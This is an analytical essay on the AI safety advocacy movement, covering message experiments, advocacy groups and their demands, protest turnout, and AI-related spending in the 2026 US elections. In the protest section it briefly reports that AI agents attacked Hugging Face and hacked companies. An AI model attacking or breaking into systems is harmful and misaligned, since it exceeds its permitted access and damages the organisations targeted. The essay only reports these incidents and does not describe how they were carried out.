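Message tests usually measure people's responses soon after they read something, but a campaign for binding rules has to keep its supporters for years. The best-known evidence that persuasion can last is a 2016 study by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla. Canvassers in Miami spent about ten minutes at voters' doors talking about transgender people and asking the voters to recall being judged for being different. A comparison group talked about recycling. The study had only about 500 voters, but the reduction in prejudice was still present three months later.

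Kalla and Broockman later combined 49 field experiments on campaigning in American general elections. Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate was zero. Contact long before an election sometimes changed minds, but the effect faded. The difference from Miami isn't very surprising, because a leaflet or a phone call about a candidate has to compete with party loyalty. People who canvass door to door about AI risk will therefore probably find it easier to make voters care about the issue than to get them to abandon their party over it.

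News coverage of protest can also raise an issue's salience, and it reaches many more people than canvassers can. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a British trial in which 2,573 people each read a real news article about a disruptive environmental protest and 649 read none. Reading one made the environment more salient. The researchers drew 100 articles at random, favouring widely read ones, so the result applies to the coverage people are likely to see, including hostile coverage. If the effect is brief, protesters would have to keep making news to sustain it.

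### Politicians as the audience

None of these experiments tested ministers, legislators or their staff, whom the head of CeSIA considers the most important people to persuade. The nearest evidence comes from a British climate campaign that organised local screenings of a 50-minute film based on expert briefings. CAST, a climate research centre, evaluated the screenings with the campaign team. Its paper *How the People’s Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026) found that each additional screening in a constituency was associated with 17% higher odds that its MP would sign the campaign's call in a given week, and five screenings with roughly double the odds.

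This was not a randomised trial. Local groups probably held more screenings in places with more supporters, where the MP might have signed anyway. The audience figures have a similar problem. Among people surveyed within 80 minutes of an event's start, 59% intended to contact a politician, compared with 74% of those surveyed after more than two hours. The longer discussion may have persuaded more people, or the less interested may have left before the later surveys.

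### Extinction, nearer harms or both

The experiments support recruiting strangers by talking about nearer harms, then talking openly about catastrophe. Extinction came last in both AI message tests, and the Hoes and Gilardi result suggests that bringing it up later need not make people care less about nearer harms. But none of these experiments shows that people who join over water use or jobs will go on to press for limits on frontier AI. The petition in Social Change Lab's March trial was for AI regulation in general, so the signatures don't settle whether they will.

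The extinction message may also have done badly because readers felt helpless. In the protest-rights trial, examples of ordinary people winning moved readers to act. A message that combines extinction with a case of public pressure changing AI policy, such as the Senate's 99–1 vote, is worth testing before campaigners give up on the subject. A message's average effect can also be a poor guide for small groups. An organisation looking for a few hundred dedicated volunteers needs a message that strongly moves a few people, and for some of them that message may be extinction.

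In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a Manifund funding proposal for its AI experiments, Social Change Lab warned that messages that work in a controlled setting may fail in real campaigns. Field experiments can test whether they do. The London School of Economics (LSE) describes one that promoted an Extinction Rebellion talk using adverts with different pictures and more or less forceful requests to attend.

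An AI version could randomly assign households to hear about extinction, a nearer harm, a nearer harm followed by catastrophe, or nothing. Every message would end by asking people to phone a legislator in favour of the same policy, mandatory outside testing of frontier models with a regulator able to block a release. The researchers would count the calls, and count again six months later. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 2% of people calling to 3%, they would need about 4,000 people in each group, and more if neighbours discussed the messages.

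The follow-up should also test the bargain that McCoy and Leicht disagree about, by asking recruits whether they would give up the testing rule in exchange for what they wanted on jobs or data centres. McCoy's coalition would look sound if people who joined over nearer harms refused about as often as people who joined over extinction. To learn about legislators, the campaign could randomly choose which districts to visit first and, before visiting the rest, compare how many legislators from the visited and unvisited districts had sponsored the bill.

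## The size, money and demands of the organisations

A field experiment with four groups of 4,000 people needs canvassers, callers and a funder. Few AI safety organisations could run one.

### Organisations and staff

In 2025 Stephen McAleese counted roughly 45 organisations and 500 people working on AI safety governance, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. Most of the organisations were under five years old. The count excludes technical organisations, which study the models themselves, and misses any group McAleese hadn't heard of. It also probably predates Pull the Plug, a British campaign launched at the end of 2025.

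The estimate of 3.6 researchers per advocate covers only the United States. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, estimated that 202.5 full-time-equivalent staff worked in research and 55.75 in advocacy. These figures are less exact than they look, because they depend on how he classified people who do both, such as someone who writes a report and then briefs senators on it. His group also needed donors to believe that advocacy was short of money. The CeSIA essay applies the American ratio to McAleese's 500 people and concludes that about a fifth of them, or 100, are "knocking on doors". This figure is a guess based on two estimates, but it is consistent with the essay author's impression that perhaps five people in France meet policymakers and journalists about these risks.

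By its 2025 summit, the UN climate convention had admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers, about 87 times McAleese's 45. The head of CeSIA admits the comparison is loose. The observers include industry associations and NGOs of every kind, while the 45 exclude technical AI safety groups and everyone who works on AI and jobs, children or discrimination. The figures also don't measure size, because a huge environmental charity and a two-person office each count once. And environmentalists have had more than fifty years to build their organisations.

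Industry lobbyists are a more useful comparison, because they compete with AI safety groups for the same officials' time. Senior European Commission staff held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying. Companies and their associations got 84 of them, including ten for Google, while civil society got 12 and academics got one. Most of the 12 civil society meetings probably didn't concern catastrophe, since the category covers every kind of campaign.

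Funders may be making the shortage of advocates worse. The Center for AI Policy failed to get funding, though the head of CeSIA thought its strategy was sound. He doesn't know the grantmakers' reasons, but suspects they find it easier to support a new research organisation than an advocacy group. He would like at least one advocate for every researcher. An equal split of the 258 American staff Green-Lowe counted would still give only about 129 advocates.

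### Groups that recruit the public

PauseAI, founded in 2023, campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development and has branches in Britain and the United States. The American branch welcomes people with any worry about AI if they agree with its solutions. In February 2026 PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen. PauseAI's British branch marched again after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported hundreds of people. London crowds therefore grew several times over in the eight months to February, but there is no sign of a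 similar jump since.

Turnout at AI safety protests in San Francisco has gone up and down. Michaël Trazzi, the former AI researcher who leads Stop the AI Race, called its March 2026 protest, with nearly 200 people, the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) put the next march, on 11 July, at about 400, but Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* gave a lower figure in its headline. Only dozens came on 17 September, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026), even though Altman and Amodei were in the city to speak at a conference. About 150 gathered on 14 November, according to Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*.

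The September march may have had low turnout because it was on a Thursday, while the others were on Saturdays. In November the group had also announced rallies in about 20 cities, so the San Francisco crowd was only part of the total. Still, neither autumn march in San Francisco matched the higher estimate for July, even though AI agents had hacked companies over the summer.

A broader coalition protested in far more places. On 20 October a group called Irreplaceable held a National Walkout to Freeze AI, with protests in more than 50 American cities, according to UA.News' *В более чем 50 городах США прошли протесты против развития ИИ*, which relayed a France 24 report. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement, Women's March, Public Citizen and Stop the AI Race. The sign-up page openly mentions catastrophic risk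 and quotes somebody who puts the chance that AI could kill all humans above 10%.

People who walked out often had concerns other than catastrophic AI risk. In Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*, a student organiser talked about cheating in exams, the climate and computer engineers' job prospects, while the organiser of the Denver rally wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres. In Boston, organisers called for a freeze on AI development until stronger safety measures were in place. But the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association listed the union's own demands, including "Schools, not screens", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). McCoy's broad coalition can clearly organise many events, but whether its members would hold out for a rule on frontier models is still unknown.

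Crowd size is a poor measure of some other groups. ControlAI focuses mainly on legislators and ran its Canadian campaign with one employee. Humans First holds town halls and promotes state "AI Bill of Rights" laws, according to The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article about the group. The Future of Life Institute has more than 35 full-time staff and runs several campaigns under the label "pro-human". Two days after the midterms, its head of US policy declared victory in *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026). The institute's newsletter has over 70,000 subscribers, but subscribers aren't members. If a message to all 70,000 were as effective as the best message in Social Change Lab's protest-rights trial, about 1,400 extra people would click on a petition.

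### The march on Washington

The most ambitious planned protest is a march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence. MIRI is asking people to pledge to take part, but it will set a date only once 100,000 have done so. On 31 May 2026, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *March to Stop Superintelligence* listed 1,056 pledges and 1,896 people signed up for notifications. In August MIRI still described the march as conditional, and nothing suggests that it has taken place since.

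The organisers chose a high threshold because they think a small march would send the wrong message. In *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, the designer of the pledge page explained that a crowd of 100,000 would show politicians that many people supported them in raising the danger. A conditional pledge is also easy to make, since nobody has to travel unless 99,999 others do. The page had 711 pledges when the post was written. A reader was discussing the post by February 2026, so the count rose by no more than about 115 a month up to the end of May. At that rate MIRI would need another 70 years to reach the threshold, though one burst of publicity could change this completely.

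Some readers wanted to start with 10,000 people, or to march in San Francisco, where more supporters live. One pointed out that big protests often grow out of smaller ones. The designer replied that a march of 10,000 would take about as much work as one of 100,000, and that people get tired of repeated requests. The London marches are some evidence for the readers' view, because PauseAI's turnout grew from a few dozen people to about 300 when it tried again. Another reader supported the march but objected to the page's statement that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, because the reader thought the chance was below 50%. MIRI could probably recruit more people by asking them to agree only with the demand.

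### Signatures

Many more people sign statements than promise to march. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban, had between 30,000 and 99,999 signatures by 31 October that year. This range comes from the Manifold prediction market *How many total signatures will the "Statement on Superintelligence" have by Halloween*, which was resolved using the total displayed with the statement, including signatures from a petition by the campaign group Eko. Even 30,000 is 28 times the number of pledges MIRI had the following May, for a fairly similar demand.

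*New statement calls for not building superintelligence* notes that the institute had already published an open letter in March 2023, calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The companies kept training. Signatures can still show officials that a position is respectable, which was part of the 2025 statement's purpose, but they don't show that the signatories will do more than sign.

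The identity of a letter's signatories can matter more than their number. AI company employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Employees take a professional risk when they criticise the race, and a company needs its researchers much more than it needs the goodwill of outside signatories. The head of CeSIA thinks staff could also object on the record when their company weakens a safety pledge, or resign publicly. Protesters in San Francisco that September asked staff to leave their jobs. The letter would count as leverage if a company changed a training run or a release because signatories refused to work on it.

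Organisations can also sign on behalf of their members. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* came out of a conference of about 90 political and civic leaders in New Orleans in January 2026. Its signatories include Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the Progressive Democrats of America and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation. Unions have officers, meetings and dues, which most AI safety groups lack. But a union's signature commits its members to little unless the union also pursues the declaration's demands in its own bargaining and lobbying.

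### What the groups ask for

The table sorts the main written demands by type and shows how the versions differ.

| Demand | Who makes it | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Head of CeSIA | Compulsory incident reports |
| | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Honest accounts of what systems can and can't do |
| Audits | Head of CeSIA | Compulsory evaluations by third parties |
| | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Independent review before development, with power to prohibit |
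| Liability | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, in its poll | Legal responsibility for harm, which 72% of likely voters supported |
| Red lines | Head of CeSIA | Limits that hold across countries |
| | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | No systems that copy or improve themselves unaided, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction |
| Pause | PauseAI | A halt to frontier development |
| | Stop the AI Race | A promise by each company to pause if all the others do |
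| | MIRI | An urgent international pause |
| | Irreplaceable | A freeze until rules give the public a say |
| Ban on superintelligence | Statement on Superintelligence | A ban until there is scientific consensus and public support |
| | MIRI's march | A worldwide treaty |
| | Stop the AI Race, November 2026 | A treaty between the United States and China |

None of these demands is clearly shared by most of the groups. A pause comes closest, but its four supporters have different conditions for starting or ending it. A company could satisfy Stop the AI Race's original demand by promising to pause, even if the pause never began because one rival refused. Irreplaceable's freeze could end once the public had a say, even if nobody had learned to control the systems. Pull the Plug doesn't fit the table because it wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops.

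Most of these groups want a halt of some kind. That is enough for a joint march, where PauseAI's chief executive told a mixed crowd that they had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". But a legislator would need to know which models to stop, who would check and what would allow work to restart.

Demands can also change quickly. Between March and November 2026, Stop the AI Race went from asking chief executives for a conditional promise to asking two governments for a treaty. Leicht doubts that a movement can drop an outdated demand without losing its members. Stop the AI Race did make a large change, but a few hundred marchers are easier to persuade than a mass membership.

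The head of CeSIA would like advocates to unite behind one demand, as ICAN persuaded hundreds of organisations to do on nuclear weapons. He thinks agreement may matter more than which demand they choose. Red lines are an obvious candidate, because more than 200 of the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI called for them. But only 32 submissions mentioned biological risk, and even a search by meaning found loss of control or something similar in just 108, about 7%. If the counts for red lines and loss of control are right, more than 90 organisations asked for red lines without raising loss of control, which is a weakness of choosing that demand.

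Only about nine submissions, or 0.6% of all submissions, mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. The head of CeSIA found them by using another AI model to recheck 64 submissions that his organisation's software had tagged as being about AI that pursues its own goals. Both this count and the 7% are approximate because they relied on AI classification. But the 7% includes the African Union and South Korea's government AI safety institute, so concern about controlling AI has spread beyond the usual campaigners.

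On present evidence, the movement does not yet pass the organisation test. A capable movement needs both large partners and a demand aimed at catastrophe. The October walkout had unions and other large partners, and the San Francisco marches had such a demand, but neither had both. It would be real progress if National Nurses United or another large partner added a specific limit on frontier models to its programme and sent its members to lobby for it. Several protests for that limit within a year, each with 5,000 people or more, would be better still. It would be a failure if the partners went back to their separate demands and the marches for a pause or a treaty still drew only a few hundred people at the end of 2027.

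### Whether donors manufactured the grass roots

Some opponents say the movement has no grassroots support, only donors' money. Transformer reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to publicise AI risk as "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money". *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a conservative blog, makes a similar charge about the September protests in San Francisco, at OpenAI's office in Bellevue and in Poland.

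The Dossier makes the most detailed case, which is against Humans First. It reports that two employees of the Center for AI Safety, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California and set up a companion lobbying organisation two months later. The Center for AI Safety has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder associated with Dustin Moskovitz. The Dossier also says that the early Humans First Instagram account consisted almost entirely of staff from organisations close to effective altruism, the movement that paid for much early AI safety research. Humans First presents itself as a movement of "everyday people", and its website doesn't name the two founders.

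If these details are right, professionals started Humans First, and it should be more open about that. But the details don't show that Coefficient Giving paid for the group. The $12 million went to the founders' employer, and The Dossier identifies no grant to Humans First. The Dossier's larger accusation, that the group exists to censor what AI systems can say, has even less support, because the article quotes no Humans First proposal to do that.

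The Dossier's own article contains the best reply to the charge. It accepts that Bannon and Beck may be sincere, since they had warned about Silicon Valley's power for years, and says that the coalition's organisers "harvested" such views instead of creating them. Finding people who already agree and giving them something to do is ordinary political organising. Polls also support this reply, because no donor could plausibly have invented the worries of most American adults. Donors fund the other side too, and Leading the Future, the pro-industry super PAC network, has reported raising more than $75 million.

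A group that speaks for a real public worry isn't necessarily a grass-roots group. As Leicht warned, politicians who detect hired support may discount genuine support too. Humans First could answer most of The Dossier's charge by publishing its donors and how many of its members pay dues or run local chapters without staff. If nearly all its money came from two or three foundations and its town halls stopped when the grants ended, The Dossier would have been right that the group isn't grass-roots, even though voters' worry is real.

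## The 2026 US elections

Politicians listen most to people who could unseat them, so elections are a good test of political leverage. In 2026, groups on both sides of the AI regulation debate spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional races. On 3 November, Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and took the majority, while voters in ten states turned against data centres. Many advocates read the two results as a single verdict on AI.

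### Who paid for the campaigns

The political network Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. According to Gage, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. The network wants light federal regulation that pre-empts state laws, and it has separate arms to support Democrats and Republicans. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces its strategy to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which built a huge fund to punish hostile candidates and reward friendly ones in both parties.

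Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Its leaders are former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. When Anthropic announced the first $20 million, it said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections. That restriction may have little effect, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other work and ask other donors to pay for campaigning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network himself.

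Two populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, concentrated on defeating candidates. Guardrails Alliance launched in June 2026 with money from AI industry employees and teachers' unions, and says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic". Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together.

### How much they spent

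Published totals for this spending differ by tens of millions of dollars. Federal records up to 6 November show $27.9 million from industry-aligned super PACs and $44.4 million from their opponents, including the populist groups. The networks' own figures, reported by NDTV Profit, are at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a total of $79 million for all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

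Some of the gap comes from differences in what the totals include. The federal figures cover only independent expenditures, which are money spent for or against a federal candidate without coordinating with a campaign. They leave out staff costs and spending on state races, such as the $2 million or more that Leading the Future spent supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. Public First's own total may also include $3 million that it passed to a committee supporting Scott Wiener in California.

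Even so, the federal figure for the industry side looks too low. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, and Stan reports about $10 million more for the general election. Together these sums exceed the federal figure by over $9 million. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) relays another of Sledge's findings, that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. Those payments might explain part of the gap. The next federal reports, due on 3 December, should settle some of this.

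Whichever figures are right, the side that wants stricter rules spent more on these races, though not necessarily more than the whole technology industry. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, spent at least $445 million on the election, mostly for Republicans and conservative groups. Counting his money on the industry's side would be misleading because he had many reasons besides AI, but he could have matched both networks' spending several times over.

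### Why the win rates mislead

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported the results. Public First backed 17 and 10 won. By win rate, the industry did much better, at 85% against 59%.

But a group can get a high win rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. Sledge compared federal records with independent race ratings shortly before the election and found that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Win rates had been similar in the primaries. By July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won theirs and one had lost, according to a CNBC story reposted by Rep. Lieu's office. The one who lost was Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, where AI and crypto groups "spent big and lost often", Fortune (2026) reported in March.

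Most of the advertisements didn't mention AI. The Los Angeles Times (2026) describes one for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced legislation on testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks. It quoted President Trump saying that she would never let voters down. An Anthropic-backed super PAC spent more than $950,000 on her primary. Money meant to promote AI safety therefore supported a candidate with a real interest in catastrophic risk, but the advertisement didn't tell voters about that interest.

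Spending of this kind can win candidates' goodwill, but it does not always win their support for the funders' positions. After Leading the Future spent its $2 million on Donalds, he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said AI could "destroy our kids".

### Alex Bores in New York

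The networks fought each other directly in a Democratic primary in Manhattan on 23 June. Jerry Nadler was retiring from a safe Democratic seat, and the crowded field to replace him included a member of the Kennedy family and Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former data scientist at Palantir. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025 and requires major AI companies to be open about their safety protocols and report safety incidents promptly.

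Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. It used its advertisements to attack his supporters rather than the law, pointing out that a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto fraudster, had spent $100,000 helping him in 2022. One advertisement included the line "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" Its ad writers apparently didn't think Democrats in Manhattan would turn against a candidate for wanting AI safety.

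Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, and its advertisements praised the RAISE Act. Another group, Dream NYC, got most of its money from one Anthropic employee and one OpenAI employee. In total, three AI-focused groups spent nearly $19 million supporting Bores, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Together with the $8 million spent against him, that makes the $27 million that Fortune (2026) reported in June. Sledge's lower figure of $21.3 million includes only the two big networks.

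Bores came a close second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs or the environment.

In an article republished by Encode AI, Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", and Encode's Nathan Calvin said that politicians had feared Leading the Future before the race but didn't particularly fear it afterwards. Both men were on the losing side and had reason to present the loss favorably. Their best evidence is that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks. But his supporters outspent his attackers by more than two to one, so his rise may have come as much from $19 million of friendly advertising as from any backlash against the attacks.

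The effect on donors is clearer. Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million but backed out after OpenAI's employees objected strongly. Ron Conway, the only named Democrat among its funders, said in October that he wouldn't donate again. That month Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The network spent little in close races that autumn and ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent.

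This is some leverage, because pressure changed how rich and powerful people spent their money. But some of the pressure came from employees rather than voters, and it changed how the industry campaigns without changing how any company builds AI. Leading the Future also says it is holding back for a "multi-cycle effort", so the spending may resume in 2028.

### The Senate race in South Carolina

The network spent more to support Darline Graham than any other candidate in a competitive general election. Graham was a Republican senator from a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that two campaign arms linked to Leading the Future put $4.8 million into the race in its final weeks. Federal records show $3.2 million, and NDTV Profit reports more than $4.1 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data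 Center Darline" and won. Graham got 46.5% of the vote, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

Carson concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you". The result is embarrassing for the industry, but the order of events weakens his inference, because most of the money arrived after Graham's seat had begun to look vulnerable. Democrats also won nearly all the statewide races in Texas, so her defeat wasn't isolated. And Andrews campaigned on many technology issues, including more protection for children online and schools without phones, so voters weren't judging her on data centres alone.

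### Eleven defeats, ten people

The populist groups had the most impressive record. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, and so did all five of Guardrails Alliance's targets in the general election. Both groups targeted Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, so the two lists contain ten people in total.

Nine of the ten were Republicans, and Gage warns that it's hard to separate the effect of the groups' money from that of the Democratic wave. Campaigners also choose targets who look beatable. Suppose each of the nine Republicans had an 80% chance of losing without these groups' involvement. If their races were independent, all nine would still lose about 13% of the time, or 39% of the time if each had a 90% chance of losing. The true chance of all nine losing would be higher, because a national wave makes vulnerable candidates more likely to lose together. A perfect record in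 a year like 2026 is therefore much less remarkable than it sounds.

The tenth target, California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, lost his House seat to Angela Gonzalez-Torres, and a wave that favoured Democrats can't explain that. Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million opposing him and $300,000 supporting her. His defeat is probably the strongest single piece of evidence of the group's influence, although incumbents lose for many reasons and money can win a race without voters caring about the donor's cause.

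Ohio offers the best evidence that data centres influenced the elections. Sherrod Brown put them at the centre of his campaign and called his opponent, Husted, "the face of data centers", according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Ohio already has 257 data centres, and 20 ballots there included local measures about them on election day. Brown won, as did other Democrats who used the issue, including Rebecca Cooke in Wisconsin and Paige Cognetti in Pennsylvania.

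### Party explains more than AI money

Comparing candidates who had the same funder but belonged to different parties is one way to separate the effect of AI from that of the wave. The table lists candidates Gage names in her account of each network's results.

| Network | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Won: Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener | Won: Pete Ricketts. Lost: Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer |
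| Leading the Future | Won: Jared Moskowitz | Lost: Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Predicting that Democrats would win and Republicans would lose would have got 12 of these 13 results right, compared with eight for predicting that Public First's candidates would win. The list is short and leaves out most of the safe seats, but if voters had been rewarding candidates for wanting AI regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done better.

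In Florida's 25th district, Moskowitz, who had the industry's support, beat Singer, who had the safety network's. Leading the Future had spent its money on Moskowitz in the primaries, before he faced Singer. The industry's critics rarely mention this race, but it doesn't help the industry's case much because Moskowitz was the Democrat.

A better test would compare the Republicans whom the populist groups targeted with other Republicans in seats that forecasters had rated equally vulnerable. Gage's guide contains no such comparison. Nearly all of these candidates may have lost, so the test should measure how far each one's vote fell short of Trump's in 2024. Politicians in close seats would have good reason to fear the groups if targeted candidates did two or three points worse than the others. No difference would mean that the groups spent their money on candidates who were losing anyway.

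### Data centres on the ballot

The votes on data centres are much easier to interpret, because voters answered a question about data centres directly. In the latest count, 40 of 41 November measures went against the industry. Both Gage's guide and *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026), dated 7 November, give this figure.

Earlier tallies covered different sets of measures. On the morning after the election, Engadget reported 45 measures. Opponents of data centres had won 33, were leading in six and had lost one, and the other five had no results yet. Opponents would reach 44 of 45 only if they won all 11 unfinished counts. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* mentions a second tracker with 46 measures, 44 of them heading for a result against data centres. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites Ballotpedia's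 figure of 46 out of 47 for every measure decided on ballots in 2026, including those before November. These differences don't affect the conclusion.

Across the ballot measures, 77% of voters rejected data centre development, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio passed bans with 76% and 77% of the vote, and a Kansas measure put a ten-year ban, which the public can vote to reverse, on the facilities that use the most water. The industry's one success, in Harwood, North Dakota, showed little support for data centres, because voters there only refused to add a review for large industrial projects. These towns weren't a random sample, since places already arguing about a data centre are more likely to hold a vote. But in an August Heatmap survey, cited in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), 75% of the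 public opposed data centres in their own communities, so the towns may not be unusual.

Residents had strong local reasons for voting this way. Jamil Davis, an organiser for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Capital B, in a story Mother Jones republished, that people he canvassed nearly always brought up utility bills and data centres. Campaigners in Memphis had fought xAI's facility over pollution and a lack of public oversight. Citizens rather than elected officials had started more than half of the measures, which suggests that people in these towns had organised around a local problem.

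The votes may not even slow construction much. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 local bans nationwide have delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to bring 38 gigawatts into operation by 2027. But it also says that OpenAI and Anthropic are now looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, partly because of delays to their giant ones. Local opposition has probably changed some costly decisions about where to build, but it hasn't yet changed any decision about which models to train or release.

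### What the exit polls can bear

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote for Congress. Advocates quote this figure more than any other from the election. It shows that people were thinking about the subject when they voted, which would have been hard to imagine two years earlier.

But the question combined two subjects, so the 56% would include voters worried only about their electricity bills as well as those who fear extinction. Voters could also call several issues major, as in Pew's issue ratings, and the answers don't show which candidate AI led them to choose.

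Another exit poll makes it hard to credit AI with the Democrats' victory. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), over half of voters called data centres a major factor, but other issues mattered more to them. Most Republicans who opposed data centres still voted Republican, which is the best evidence from the election on whether people will abandon their party over AI.

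The Democrats' victory has a simpler explanation. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump, with most voters disapproving of his tariffs and the military action against Iran. Majorities of young voters, Latinos and women said the cost of living was crucial to their vote. In NBC's poll, AI reached a majority only when the answers "crucial" and "major" were combined.

AI could still have decided some seats. If one voter in 50 switched from the Republican to the Democrat over data centres, the margin would move by four points, enough to flip a close district. Exit pollsters would get a much better estimate than the 56% by asking people who had changed parties since 2024 for their main reason.

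### Three things voters might have meant

Voters clearly rejected data centres in their own towns. They may also have punished politicians for taking technology companies' money, but that is less certain, because Republicans did badly whether or not they took it, and Public First's money came largely from the same industry. There is very little evidence that concern about catastrophic AI risk affected how people voted.

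None of the reported ballot measures concerned rules for frontier models. In his victory speech, Jon Ossoff, who easily won his Senate race in Georgia, spoke of "tech titans" who "build bunkers" while warning that AI could kill everyone. The line was as much an attack on billionaires as a warning about AI. Even the Future of Life Institute didn't claim that voters had backed its proposed ban on superintelligence. The complaints against AI companies in Kleinman's victory statement were about chatbot companions for children, the replacement of workers and unwanted data centres.

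The new members of Congress are a better sign. Wiener and Rutinel, the architects of broad state AI laws in California and Colorado, both won House seats with help from Public First. Rutinel made his record on AI regulation central to his campaign. Such members can draft bills and persuade colleagues even if voters elected them mainly because of prices, so the election may have strengthened the policy community more than the movement.

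### How each side reads the result

Advocates say politicians now have more to fear from voters than from AI money. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective predicted, in a syndicated story that NDTV Profit carried, that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of being on the wrong side of voters. Bores called an alliance with the worst of the industry "kryptonite" for a campaign. Politicians' beliefs about the elections matter, perhaps more than what happened. If enough members of Congress think Graham lost her seat because of AI money, they'll act on that belief, whatever a careful analysis later finds.

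Industry supporters point to their 41 winners and to Senate rules. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes", so anyone serious about it needs a broad coalition. His argument is self-serving but correct. Blocking a bill is much easier than passing one, and a network with allies in both parties can do it without winning many close races. Republicans seem to think the problem was communication. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the slogan "beat China" hadn't worked where the party needed it to. Politicians who conclude this will look for a better slogan rather than a different policy.

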